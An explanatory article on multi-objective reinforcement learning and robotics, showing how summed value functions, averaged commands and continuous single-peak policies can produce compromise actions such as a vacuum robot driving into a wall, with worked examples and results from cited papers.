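# Compromise actions when conflicting value functions are added together

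## Value functions, components and the obstacle example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. An agent with several goals often keeps a separate estimate of how well each action serves each goal, then adds the estimates and takes the action with the highest total. That action may not have the highest value in any of the separate estimates. For example, when a robot is heading for an obstacle, one estimate may be highest for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, while their sum is highest for driving straight ahead.

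Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, gives numbers for a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall:

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cleaning | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Either estimate alone would turn the robot away from the wall, but their sum drives the robot into it. Weighting the estimates unequally can prevent this, but with these numbers the robot still goes straight ahead whenever cleaning has between 0.8 and 1.2 times the weight of collision avoidance.

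### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act, here the robot's position a short way from the wall. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here left, straight or right. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number such as −10 for a collision or +1 for picking up dirt. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a collision two steps ahead counts as −8.1. A *policy* π is a rule, such as "always pass obstacles on the left", that gives the probability of each action in each state.

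The *Q-function* of a policy gives the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and then following that policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\ \middle|\ \pi,\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

The superscript π means that the value depends on the policy the robot follows afterwards. Driving straight for one more step has a much higher value if the robot will swerve on the next step than if it will not.

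### Why anyone adds value functions

Designers often write rewards as sums in the first place. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a simulated lunar lander whose reward adds a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and smaller terms for staying upright and slowing down. Suppose that a reward has m such parts, each with a weight:

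$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Then, for any one fixed policy π, the Q-functions add in exactly the same way:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here Q_i^π is the expected discounted sum of the i-th reward alone. The proof is that the starting state, first action and policy together fix the probability of every possible future, so all m expectations are over the same futures, and the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. Suppose turning left brings a 10% chance of an immediate collision and is certain to pick up a piece of dirt, with nothing after that. If the collision part is worth −1 and the cleaning part +1, the total is 0. A learner trained only on the combined reward would also arrive at 0. Each R_i can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, since only the adding has to be linear. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues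 (2017) note in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the parts must share one discount factor.

MacGlashan and colleagues keep the parts separate to see which reward is driving a decision. Because the identity keeps the weights outside the Q_i, a designer can also evaluate the same policy under new weights without relearning anything. If the new weights change what the agent does, however, the old Q-functions describe a policy that it no longer follows. Tajmajer wants the owner of the vacuum cleaner to be able to trade carefulness against cleanliness after training.

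Splitting the task also shrinks the learning problem. Laroche and colleagues test their methods on a maze game with about 10^28 states, while a value function for a single piece of fruit needs little more than the player's position. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) describes a simulated house robot that has to vacuum, watch strangers and put out fires. A single learner for the whole task scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, less than the 8.6 of a simple hand-written program. Five small learners, with another learner choosing which of them to follow, scored 13.6. The five-learner system does not add values, so its score supports splitting the task but not summing the values.

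The identity fails when the Q-functions assume different policies. For example, if one Q-function assumes that the robot goes left at the next step and another assumes that it goes right, their sum describes a future that the robot cannot have, even if each value is correct for its own policy. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the quality of the resulting policy depends on the learning rule. Under Sarsa, each Q-function learns from the action that the whole agent takes next, and the summed values lead to a globally optimal policy. Under Q-learning, each one learns as if the next action were the one with the highest value under that Q-function alone (Laroche and colleagues call such values *egocentric*), and the resulting behavior is suboptimal.

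If the vacuum cleaner's two estimates were exact Q-functions for the policy it actually follows, both in the units of the total reward, their sum would be right and driving straight ahead would bring the most reward. A crash means that one of these conditions has failed, or that the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. Tajmajer's example seems to have at least two faults. The collision-avoidance function is a poor one, because it gives 0.6 to driving at a wall. Tajmajer also rescales each list so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, which erases the difference between a component with a collision at stake and one with a crumb at stake. If the two lists instead stood for cleaning and recharging, and a third list gave −10 to straight ahead and 0 to either side, the totals would be −8.9 for straight ahead and 1 for either side, and the robot would turn.

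### Compromise actions and destructive interference

A *component* is one of the value functions that an agent combines. It is also called a module, advisor or subagent, depending on the paper. The *combined reward* is the weighted sum of the components' rewards, and it is the standard for judging the agent's actions. A *mode* is a separate peak in a value function or in a distribution over actions. An obstacle in the middle of the road typically creates two modes, one for passing on each side, with a valley between them. The vacuum cleaner's summed value function has a single mode where the valley should be.

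A *compromise action* maximizes the weighted sum of the components, Σ w_i Q_i(s,a), but does not maximize any individual component Q_i(s,a). *Destructive interference* occurs when a compromise action earns less combined reward than another available action would.

Many compromise actions involve no destructive interference. Toby Tyrrell's 1993 thesis on action selection in animals and robots listed the ability to choose compromise actions among fourteen requirements for a good mechanism, because such an action can be the best one when all the goals are counted together. Crabbe, in the proceedings *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, gives the example of an animal that needs food and water. One site has good food, a distant site has good water, and a third has mediocre supplies of both. Suppose the good supplies are worth 10 each and the mediocre ones 7 each, and travel subtracts 5 to reach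 either good site, 7 to go between them, and 3 to reach the mixed site. For food alone, the good food site is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the mixed site 7 − 3 = 4. The same calculation applies to water, so neither component ranks the mixed site first. For both needs together, the mixed site is worth 14 − 3 = 11 and visiting both good sites is worth 20 − 12 = 8, so the animal should go to the mixed site.

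Shard theory, a research program on how values form in brains and trained networks, uses a looser notion of component. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes *shards* as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. Proponents picture the active shards as "bidding" for or against actions, but these bids need not be Q-values or combine by addition.

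### Values, probabilities and commands

A component can pass on a value for every action, a probability for every action, or just a command. Combining the components' outputs goes wrong in a different way in each case.

Values carry the most information. Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that they record how much a component loses when the agent does something else, and so where it can give way with little loss. Humphrys's 1996 paper has a small example with two actions. The first component values them at 1.1 and 1, and the second at 0 and 0.9. The components prefer different actions, but the sums are 1.1 and 1.9, so the second action wins. The first component loses 0.1 and the second gains 0.9. The method's weakness is that it depends on the units of the values. Multiplying the first component's values by ten doesn't change its preferences, but the sums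 become 11 and 10.9, so the first action wins instead.

Combining action probabilities instead of values removes the need for a common unit and allows components that have no value function. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes hand-written rules among its modules, such as a rule that sets the probability of moving forward to 0 when lava lies ahead. If a second module gives moving forward a probability of 1, an equal average sends the agent into the lava half the time, whereas multiplying the two probabilities keeps the probability of moving forward at 0.

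At the obstacle the advantage can run the other way. Let one component give left, straight and right the probabilities 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, and let the other give them in reverse order. The average is 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, which keeps both modes and leaves straight ahead the least likely action, though an agent that draws a fresh action at every step may still dither between the two sides. The product, rescaled to sum to 1, is about 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26, and straight ahead is now the most likely action. Adding Q-values has the same effect as multiplying probabilities when the agent picks actions by the common Boltzmann rule. That rule makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the *temperature* τ sets how random the choice is, and

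$$e^{(Q_1+Q_2)/\tau} = e^{Q_1/\tau} \times e^{Q_2/\tau}$$

With commands, each component submits only its preferred action. If one command is 30 degrees left and the other is 30 degrees right, the average is zero degrees, straight at the obstacle. The average is the same however badly both components would have scored that heading, because neither submits a score. A sum of values is safer in this respect, since an action that every component ranks last cannot have the highest total. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997), an architecture for mobile robots, avoids averaging commands by having each module vote on every possible action. Voting of this kind does not stop the vacuum cleaner from going straight ahead, which is both components' second choice.

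Changing the weights does not always fix the problems caused by averaging commands. In *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise*, Mengers and Brock (2026) describe a robot whose target lies behind a concave obstacle, so the target's pull and the obstacle's push point in opposite directions. Any weighted sum of the two lies along the same line, which means the robot can move forward, back up or stop, but it cannot move sideways around the obstacle.

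An agent can also carry out one of the submitted commands unchanged instead of averaging them. In *Full list of action selection methods*, Humphrys distinguishes methods that do this from methods that search all the actions for a compromise. Choosing one of the submitted commands would keep the vacuum cleaner from hitting the wall and Crabbe's animal from going to the mixed site, which neither component would propose.

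Crabbe argues that Tyrrell used "compromise" interchangeably for a blend of movements, such as a heading midway between two preferred headings, and for an option that wins a vote among the components, such as the mixed site. In Crabbe's simulations of blended movement, the best compromise was barely better than a simple strategy of skirting the danger, whereas the mixed site shows how much a compromise between whole options might gain. Crabbe suspects that confusion between the two meanings explains some of the disagreement over whether compromise is worthwhile.

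## How a sum can peak where no component does

When an agent makes a single decision and nothing follows it, each component is a list of numbers, one for each action. The components cannot be based on different assumptions about what the agent will do later, but their sum can still be highest for an action that has the highest value in none of them. This happens when Tajmajer's vacuum cleaner drives into the wall.

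### When the middle action wins

Suppose two components with equal weights have different first choices, and each gives its own first choice a value of 1 and the other's a value of 0. Both give a third action a value of m. Each first choice totals 1 and the third action totals 2m, so the third action has the highest total whenever m is greater than 1/2. If the components value the third action differently, it has the highest total when those values add up to more than 1. In the vacuum cleaner example, the values for straight ahead are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1.

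The middle action can still win when the weights are unequal. If one component has weight 1 and the other a larger weight w, the middle action totals m(w + 1), which beats the heavier component's first choice as long as w is less than m/(1 − m). The heavier component's first choice therefore wins only if w is above 1.5 when m = 0.6, and only if w is above 9 when m = 0.9.

A compromise can also win with less value per component when there are more components. Suppose each of n components has a different best action, worth 1 to that component and 0 to the rest. An action worth the same amount to every component has the highest sum once that amount exceeds 1/n, so with ten components, an action worth only 0.11 to each can win. d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, add up Q-values for the objects in a small grid game and warn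 that the values are more likely to contradict each other as the number of objects grows.

With only two actions, a sum cannot produce a compromise. An action that no component ranks first has a lower value than the other action in every component, so its total is also lower.

If m is below 1/2, the middle action loses under every choice of positive weights, because the heavier component's first choice always scores at least half of the total weight. An action worth 0.49 to both components never wins, although many people would prefer it to one that gives everything to one side. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend toward extreme solutions in such cases. Its example is choosing a rectangular plot with a large area and a short fence, scored as half the area minus half the perimeter. Every square is a sensible choice, since no other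 rectangle encloses as much with the same length of fence. But a square with sides of 2 scores 2 − 4 = −2, one with sides of 10 scores 50 − 20 = 30, and the score keeps rising with size, so maximizing the score never selects a moderate plot.

### Smooth value functions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is always something between two preferred headings. Let a be the heading, where −1 passes an obstacle on the left, 1 passes it on the right and 0 points straight at it. Let the two components be

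$$Q_1(a) = -(a+1)^2, \qquad Q_2(a) = -(a-1)^2$$

Their sum is

$$Q_1(a)+Q_2(a) = -2a^2-2$$

which has a single peak at a = 0. The sum is −2 there and −4 at either component's first choice. Between the two first choices each component's values run from −4 to 0, and straight ahead is worth −1 to both. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.75, well above 1/2.

Weighting the components by w₁ and w₂ puts the sum's peak at (w₂ − w₁)/(w₁ + w₂). If the left-hand component has three times the weight of the other, the peak is at −0.5. It reaches −1 only if the other component has zero weight.

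Bell curves can behave differently. Take two Gaussian curves of equal height with a standard deviation of 1 and centers at −c and c:

$$Q_1(a) = e^{-(a+c)^2/2}, \qquad Q_2(a) = e^{-(a-c)^2/2}$$

Each Gaussian ranks the headings in the same order as a quadratic with the same center, so any difference in the result comes from how fast the values fall. A quadratic falls faster and faster with distance from its center, while a Gaussian levels off. When the agent is already far from a Gaussian component's peak, moving farther away therefore lowers that component's value only a little more.

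Statisticians have studied such sums because they describe populations made up of two groups. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, trace the basic result to work from 1953 and 1964: two equal Gaussians merge into a single central peak if and only if their centers are at most two standard deviations apart. To see why, set the slope of the sum to zero, which gives

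$$a = c\,\tanh(ca)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through 0 with slope 1 and levels off at 1. One solution is always a = 0. To the right of 0, the right-hand side starts with slope c² and bends downward, so it meets the left-hand side a second time only if c is greater than 1. The proof in *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) uses the curvature at the midpoint, which has the same sign as c² − 1. When c is above 1, the curvature is positive and the midpoint is the bottom of a valley.

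Solving the equation for several distances shows how the central peak splits:

| Distance between centers, in standard deviations | Centers | Highest points of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | ±1.00 | 0 |
| 2.1 | ±1.05 | ±0.53 |
| 2.4 | ±1.20 | ±1.00 |
| 3.0 | ±1.50 | ±1.46 |
| 4.0 | ±2.00 | ±2.00 |

The peaks always lie slightly inside the centers, even in the last row, where the difference is too small to show. A smooth curve is flat at its top, so a small step from there toward the other center lowers that component less than it raises the other. A heading of 1.46 is technically a compromise action, since neither component peaks there, but for most purposes it's the same as 1.5. When values are smooth and the range of actions is continuous, how far the choice has moved matters more than whether it counts as a compromise.

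Unequal weights make a single peak more likely. Under a condition reported by Améndola and colleagues, a sum with weights of 9 to 1 always has a single peak when the centers are up to about 2.9 standard deviations apart. At that distance, though, the peak is close to the heavier component's center. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the two-standard-deviation threshold to actions with several dimensions, for Gaussians of the same shape.

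The sum of two Gaussians with different shapes can have a third peak. In an example from Améndola and colleagues, an action consists of two numbers, which could be a robot's speed and its position in the lane. The first component is centered at (1, 0), and its value falls slowly as the first number changes (a variance of 1) and quickly as the second changes (a variance of 0.1). The second component is centered at (0, 1), with the two variances swapped. The sum has a peak near each center and another near (0, 0), where each number is close to the center of the component that is more sensitive to it. If each component is worth 1 at its own center, both are worth about 0.61 at (0, 0). The sum is therefore about 1.21 there and about 1.00 at either center, so a designer who looked only for the two original peaks would miss the best action.

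An extra peak can be lower than the others. Améndola and colleagues also describe three round Gaussians at the corners of a triangle, whose sum has one peak at the center and three more on the lines from the center to the corners. The central peak is about half a percent lower than the other three, so an agent that takes the maximum would not choose it.

### No alternative is better for every component

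However the components are shaped, a sum with positive weights never selects an action if some other action is better for every component. Let a* be the action with the highest weighted sum, and suppose that another action b had a higher value for each component. Multiplying each value by its positive weight and adding up would give

$$\sum_{i} w_i Q_i(b) > \sum_{i} w_i Q_i(a^*)$$

which contradicts the assumption that a* has the highest sum. The same argument rules out any b that is better for one component and no worse for the rest. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* calls an action with no such rival *efficient*, and other authors call it *undominated* or *Pareto optimal*. An average of the components' commands has no such guarantee.

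The guarantee is weak, because all three of the vacuum cleaner's actions are undominated, including the one that hits the wall. The two components rank any pair of these actions in opposite orders. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider people comparing two car journeys, one faster and the other safer. They argue that someone who declines to rank the two may be rational, and they propose a way of learning from people that accepts "incomparable" as an answer. A weighted sum gives every action a single score, so it ranks the two journeys even if the person who set the weights would not.

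### What went wrong at the wall

The proof helps locate the fault when adding the values leads to a bad action. For each better action, at least one component must have given it a value no higher than that of the action taken. The cleaning component gives 0.5 to going straight ahead and 0 to turning right, which is reasonable if there is dirt ahead. But it gives turning left a higher value than either, so only the collision-avoidance component can be keeping the robot from turning left. That component gives 0 to turning left and 0.6 to driving into a wall.

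These numbers seem inconsistent with the component's reward, which is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In a single decision nothing is worse than a certain crash, so straight ahead should have the lowest value, which is 0 after rescaling. If both turns are safe, the correct rescaled values for left, straight and right are 1, 0 and 1, and the totals are 2, 0.5 and 1. The robot then turns left, which is the best action for cleaning and as good as any for collision avoidance, so the two components do not really conflict.

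Rescaling could not have turned a certain crash into a 0.6, but it can cause harm when the crash is only likely. Suppose that turning left is certain to hit something, going straight has a 40% chance of a crash and turning right is safe. The collision values are −1, −0.4 and 0, which rescale to exactly the 0, 0.6 and 1 of the original example. Two different sets of cleaning values rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0:

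| | Left | Straight | Right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | −1 | −0.4 | 0 | Right |
| Cleaning, only a crumb at stake | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | Left |
| Total with a crumb at stake | −0.98 | −0.39 | 0 | Right |
| Cleaning, a full piece of dirt at stake | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Left |
| Total with a full piece at stake | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Straight |

After rescaling, the robot goes straight in both cases. Going straight earns the most combined reward when the robot could collect a full piece of dirt, but when it could collect only a crumb, it accepts a 40% risk of a crash for almost no reward, which is destructive interference. The rescaled lists are identical in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether the compromise does harm.

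### Adding a penalty for the obstacle

In the steering example, the quadratic components contain no information about the obstacle. If the obstacle blocks every heading between −0.3 and 0.3, and both components subtract a penalty K in that range, straight ahead totals −2 − 2K. The best headings that clear the obstacle are −0.3 and 0.3, each of which totals −2(0.3)² − 2 = −2.18. The agent therefore steers to the edge of the obstacle when K is above 0.09. If only one component includes the penalty, K has to be above 0.18.

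A heading of 0.3 is still a compromise, since the components' first choices remain −1 and 1, both outside the penalized range. Raising K to a million would not move the heading farther out, because the penalty only rules out the blocked headings. Among the remaining headings, the sum of the quadratics is still highest at those closest to the middle.

That heading is safe for an agent that steers exactly where it intends to, but an agent with less precise steering would often clip the obstacle. Suppose the actual heading differs from the intended one by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. If the components account for this error, the expected penalty shrinks steadily as the intended heading moves from 0.2 to 0.4. Once K is above 0.16, the agent aims for 0.4, which leaves just enough room for the largest error. It would keep a wider distance only if the penalty extended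 beyond the obstacle.

### Weights that change with the state

Tajmajer leaves the components' values alone and changes their weights from one state to the next. Near a wall, a decision about collisions matters more than one about cleaning, so collision avoidance should get more weight there. Tajmajer measures how much is at stake for component i with a *decision value*, the expected discounted sum of the absolute values of its rewards:

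$$D_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,|r_{i,t+k+1}|\ \middle|\ s_t=s\right]$$

Because the decision value D_i uses absolute values, a likely crash and a likely piece of dirt both raise it. The agent learns D_i from experience alongside the Q-function. An S-shaped function turns D_i into a weight d_i between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when D_i is at its average for that component and about 0.73 when it is one standard deviation above average. The agent multiplies each rescaled list of values by d_i and by a priority that the owner sets, then adds the lists. If collision avoidance has a weight of 0.73 at the wall and cleaning has 0.5, the totals are 0.50 for left, 0.69 for straight and 0.73 for right, and the robot turns away.

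This works only when one component has clearly more at stake. If a piece of dirt lies against the wall, both weights may be high, and then they don't resolve the conflict. In Tajmajer's definition of decision value, π is the component's own policy. A collision-avoidance policy that worked perfectly would never crash, so its decision value would be 0 even right next to a wall. In practice, the agent learns decision values from its actual behavior, which includes some random actions and crashes, and Tajmajer reports that the collision weight does rise near walls.

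Tajmajer tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that sees a small square of the floor in front of it. It gets −1 for each collision, +1 for each piece of dirt, a small reward for recharging, and −1 for every step with a nearly empty battery. Tajmajer trained six agents with decision values and six with fixed weights, all with equal priorities, and then ran each of them for 100 episodes under ten sets of priorities. The table gives the average total of the three rewards:

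| Priorities for collisions, cleaning and recharging | With decision values | With fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −75.9 | −38.5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −42.1 | −23.7 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | −69.6 | −27.7 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | −74.4 | −207.3 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −125.6 | −224.2 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −114.5 | −69.3 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −130.1 | −74.2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −74.1 | −90.6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −293.3 | −543.4 |
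| 0, 0, 1 | −327.2 | −123.3 |

Decision values gave the better total in four of the ten settings, and weighting the three rewards by the priorities doesn't change the winner in any of them. With equal priorities, the agents with decision values did worse on all three goals, with a collision score of −88.4 compared with −61.0 for fixed weights. The method helped most when cleaning had the highest priority and collision avoidance still had some weight. At priorities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, the collision score improved from −218.9 to −90.0 with almost no change in cleaning. The method is meant for this situation, because with fixed weights cleaning can outweigh collision avoidance even when the agent is at a wall.

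In the last three rows, only one component has any weight, and multiplying its values by a positive number cannot change which action is highest. The differences in those rows must therefore come from training, and they are as large as any in the table. With six agents on each side, it's hard to know how much of the differences in the other rows is also due to training.

Tajmajer emphasizes the loss relative to each agent's own score with equal priorities. When the priorities changed, the agents with decision values lost 27.5% on average, and the others lost 69.1%. But the agents with decision values started from lower scores, so the same loss in points is a smaller percentage for them. Tajmajer suggests that decision values add noise when no reward is near. All the actions then have similar values, and small changes in the weights can make the robot follow a different component at every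 step. The experiment did not record how often a compromise caused a crash, so it doesn't directly test the explanation of the wall example.

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues use a simpler rule, dividing the Q-values for each object by the square of its distance from the agent. An object three steps away gets a ninth of the weight of one that is a single step away. Their agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. After training on one fixed layout and testing on random ones, nearly 100% of the objects it collected were of the right kind, compared with 15% for an agent that used a plain sum. The better agent also learned differently, because it credited each reward only to the object it had touched. The authors say that each change helped by itself but that only the two together produced the high scores. They also say that the weighting is not guaranteed to work in every situation. Two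 objects at equal distances on opposite sides, for instance, still get equal weights.

State-dependent weights can also go into the reward during training, so that the agent learns one policy and has nothing to add up when it acts. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* for a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright while driving around obstacles. The weight on balance is 0 when the robot is upright and rises in proportion to its tilt, and the rest goes to navigation. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 98% of runs on a fixed map and 95% on the hardest random maps. Blending the actions of separately trained balance and navigation policies in fixed proportions succeeded in 39% of runs on the fixed map and none on the hardest random maps.

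The trained robot's largest tilt in a run averaged 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees, and at that angle the weight given to balance is only about 0.09. Huang and colleagues did not test a small constant weight, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from varying the weight. Their formula also depends only on the angle of tilt, not on how fast the robot is tipping or how close it is to an obstacle.

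## Averaged commands and policies with a single peak

Even when the sum of the components has a peak on each side of an obstacle, an agent can drive into the obstacle if it averages at a later step. Suppose two components value steering headings along Gaussian curves with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, one peaking 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. Their sum is about 1 at either peak and about 0.02 straight ahead, where the obstacle is. An agent that picks the heading with the highest sum passes on one side, but an agent that averages the two components' best headings goes straight, where the sum is lowest between the peaks.

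### Averaging steering commands

Averaging commands is correct for some components. Urain, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, treat each command g_k as the center of a Gaussian distribution over actions with variance σ_k². The product of these distributions is another Gaussian, and its peak is the weighted average of the commands:

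$$a^* = \frac{\sum_k g_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so averaging commands gives the same result as adding quadratic value functions, which always leaves a single peak in the middle. Urain and colleagues point out that this assumes each component has one best action and that other actions get worse with distance from it. That may be true of reaching a target, but it is false of avoiding an obstacle, where left and right can be equally good and the heading between them is bad.

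The problem arose in robotics with *potential fields*, a method that Oussama Khatib introduced in the 1980s. The target pulls on the robot, each obstacle pushes it away, and the robot follows the sum. Suppose the robot must pass through a doorway 1.5 meters wide, the target pulls with a strength of 1, and each doorpost pushes with a strength of 1/d² at a distance of d meters. On the center line, the sideways pushes cancel, but the backward pushes add up and peak at about 1.37. This is stronger than the pull, so even a robot only half a meter wide stops in front of the doorway.

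In 1991 Yoram Koren and Johann Borenstein listed this failure to pass between nearby obstacles among the method's inherent limitations. The others were getting trapped where the forces cancel, and oscillating near obstacles and in narrow passages.

Urain and colleagues replaced the sum of commands with a search for the action that maximizes the product of the components' distributions. Their obstacle component is indifferent among all safe accelerations and gives zero probability to those that would not slow the robot enough. The controller draws 10,000 candidate accelerations, scores them under every component, and repeats this once around the best ones. They tested it on a simulated seven-joint arm, along with potential fields and a later method that also sums commands, Riemannian motion policies. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the arm reached its target position:

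| Obstacles | Potential fields | Riemannian motion policies | Product of distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sphere | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cross | 90 | 94 | 98 |
| Double cross | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| First cage | 43 | 55 | 89 |
| Second cage | 4 | 5 | 46 |

Only two collisions occurred in all these runs, so nearly all the failures were arms that didn't reach the target. When the arm also had to reach the target at a given angle, the product succeeded in 14 runs in the second cage, and the other two methods succeeded in one each. The authors suggest adding a planner for scenes this hard. Much of the improvement must come from the shape of the obstacle component, because with Gaussian components the product would have given the same answer as averaging.

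### Fuzzy controllers

A *fuzzy controller* works from rules such as "if an obstacle is close ahead, turn left or turn right", each of which applies to some degree. Together the rules produce a curve μ(a) that gives the strength of the recommendation for each heading a. The motors need one number, and a common way to get it is to take the curve's center of mass:

$$a^* = \frac{\int a\,\mu(a)\,da}{\int \mu(a)\,da}$$

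If the curve has equal humps at −30 and +30 degrees, the center of mass is at 0 degrees, where the recommendation may have no strength. Making one side stronger helps only a little. If the left hump has an area of 3 and the right hump an area of 2, the center of mass is (−90 + 60)/5 = −6 degrees, which probably still hits the obstacle.

Another standard method averages all the headings that tie for the highest strength. It gives −30 when the left hump is slightly taller, but 0 again when the humps are equally tall. Taking the center of mass of the largest hump alone avoids the problem, as long as the controller breaks ties by picking a side.

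### Voting on candidate commands

In Rosenblatt's DAMN architecture, an arbiter adds up the modules' weighted votes for and against each candidate command and carries out the winner. Suppose the target is straight ahead, behind an obstacle:

| | 30° left | Straight | 30° right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Reach the target | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The robot turns left. If each module had output only its highest-rated command, the obstacle module would have had to output one of its two tied commands, say 30 degrees left. Averaging that with straight ahead would give 15 degrees left, and the robot might clip the obstacle.

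If a module votes only for its preferred heading and similar ones, its votes cannot show how bad it would be to go straight ahead. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) uses votes of this kind in small simulated robots that collect items and have to avoid each other. Each robot has eight sensors, each with its own learner that recommends one of eight directions. The controller places a narrow Gaussian bump of votes around each recommendation, adds the bumps, and picks a direction at random, with probability proportional to its total votes.

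Whether the procedure avoids compromise actions depends on the width of the bumps. In the published version the standard deviation is 2 degrees and the directions are 45 degrees apart, so neighboring directions get practically no votes and the draw picks at random among the learners' recommendations. With a standard deviation of 90 degrees, the compromise would return. If four learners recommended forward and four backward, forward and backward would get about 4.5 votes each and the two sideways directions about 4.9 each.

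The robots need to store only 16 states, compared with 256 for a single learner that handles all eight sensors. In two of three arenas they collected about as many items as robots using a fixed avoidance procedure. In the third, which had two home bases, they collected fewer. Shtossel and Kaminka suspect that the random draw made the robots behave inconsistently in ambiguous situations.

### Networks that output one action

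Many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The simplest approach is to train a network to output one action for each observation and penalize the squared difference from the demonstrated action. If half the demonstrators steered to −30 degrees and half to +30 around the same obstacle, an output of 30 has an average penalty of (0 + 60²)/2 = 1,800, while an output of 0 has a penalty of 30² = 900. The mean of the demonstrated actions always has the lowest average penalty, so a perfectly trained network would drive straight at the obstacle. Even if 90% of the demonstrators went left, the network would steer only to −24 degrees.

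Having the network output a Gaussian distribution instead does not help. The best-fitting Gaussian for the evenly split demonstrations has a mean of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of 30 degrees. Its most likely heading is straight ahead, and about 26% of its samples fall within 10 degrees of that, although no demonstrator steered there.

Averaging can also fail in grasping. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that people pick up by either the handle or the rim. The average of the two grasps may not hold the cup. Predicting a whole sequence of movements at once makes the motion smoother, but the network can still average two different sequences. One remedy in the survey is to sort the demonstrated actions into clusters and have the network choose a cluster, then predict a small correction within it.

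An agent that learns from rewards could settle on one side instead of the middle, but it does not always do so. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that starts midway between opposite goals and is free to go to any of them. The agent hardly moved with a Gaussian policy, but it set off toward different goals with a policy that could represent several peaks.

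### Why a continuous rule must fail somewhere

The trouble remains even if every demonstrator in the same position does the same thing. Suppose each car passes an obstacle on the side of the road it approaches from. Let f(y) be the steering angle for a car y meters to the right of the road's center, with f(−1) = −30 and f(1) = 30. If f is continuous (has no jumps), it takes every value from −30 to 30 as y goes from −1 to 1, so at some position in between, the car steers straight ahead.

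If the obstacle blocks headings between −10 and 10 degrees, the car picks a blocked heading across a range of positions. For f(y) = 30y, this range extends a third of a meter to either side of the center. Making the rule 100 times steeper near the center shrinks the range to about 3 millimeters on either side but can't eliminate it.

A car that briefly heads toward the obstacle won't necessarily crash, because it can correct its course a moment later. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore prove the result for whole trajectories. If the steering rule and the car's physics are both continuous, a small change in the starting position changes the path only slightly. Gradually moving the start from the left side of the road to the right moves the path across the obstacle, so at least one path hits it. The proof assumes that the car must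 reach its goal within a fixed time, so it doesn't cover a car that stops and waits.

A continuous rule can be safe if it always passes the obstacle on the same side, though cars starting on the other side then take a longer route. But if the possible starting positions form a ring around the obstacle and the goal is in one place, every continuous rule fails from some starting position.

Zou and colleagues found the predicted failures in simulated driving with standard neural networks, which are continuous. Networks trained by two common methods steered left when the car started on the left and right when it started on the right, but went straight when it started near the center. The dangerous starting positions covered less than a centimeter, so tests from random positions made the networks look safe. In a second task, where the car had to pass ahead of an oncoming vehicle or yield to it,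 the networks chose an acceleration between the two. Zou and colleagues also ran a real robot at 0.3 meters per second toward a square obstacle. Under a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from either side but hit it when it started from the center.

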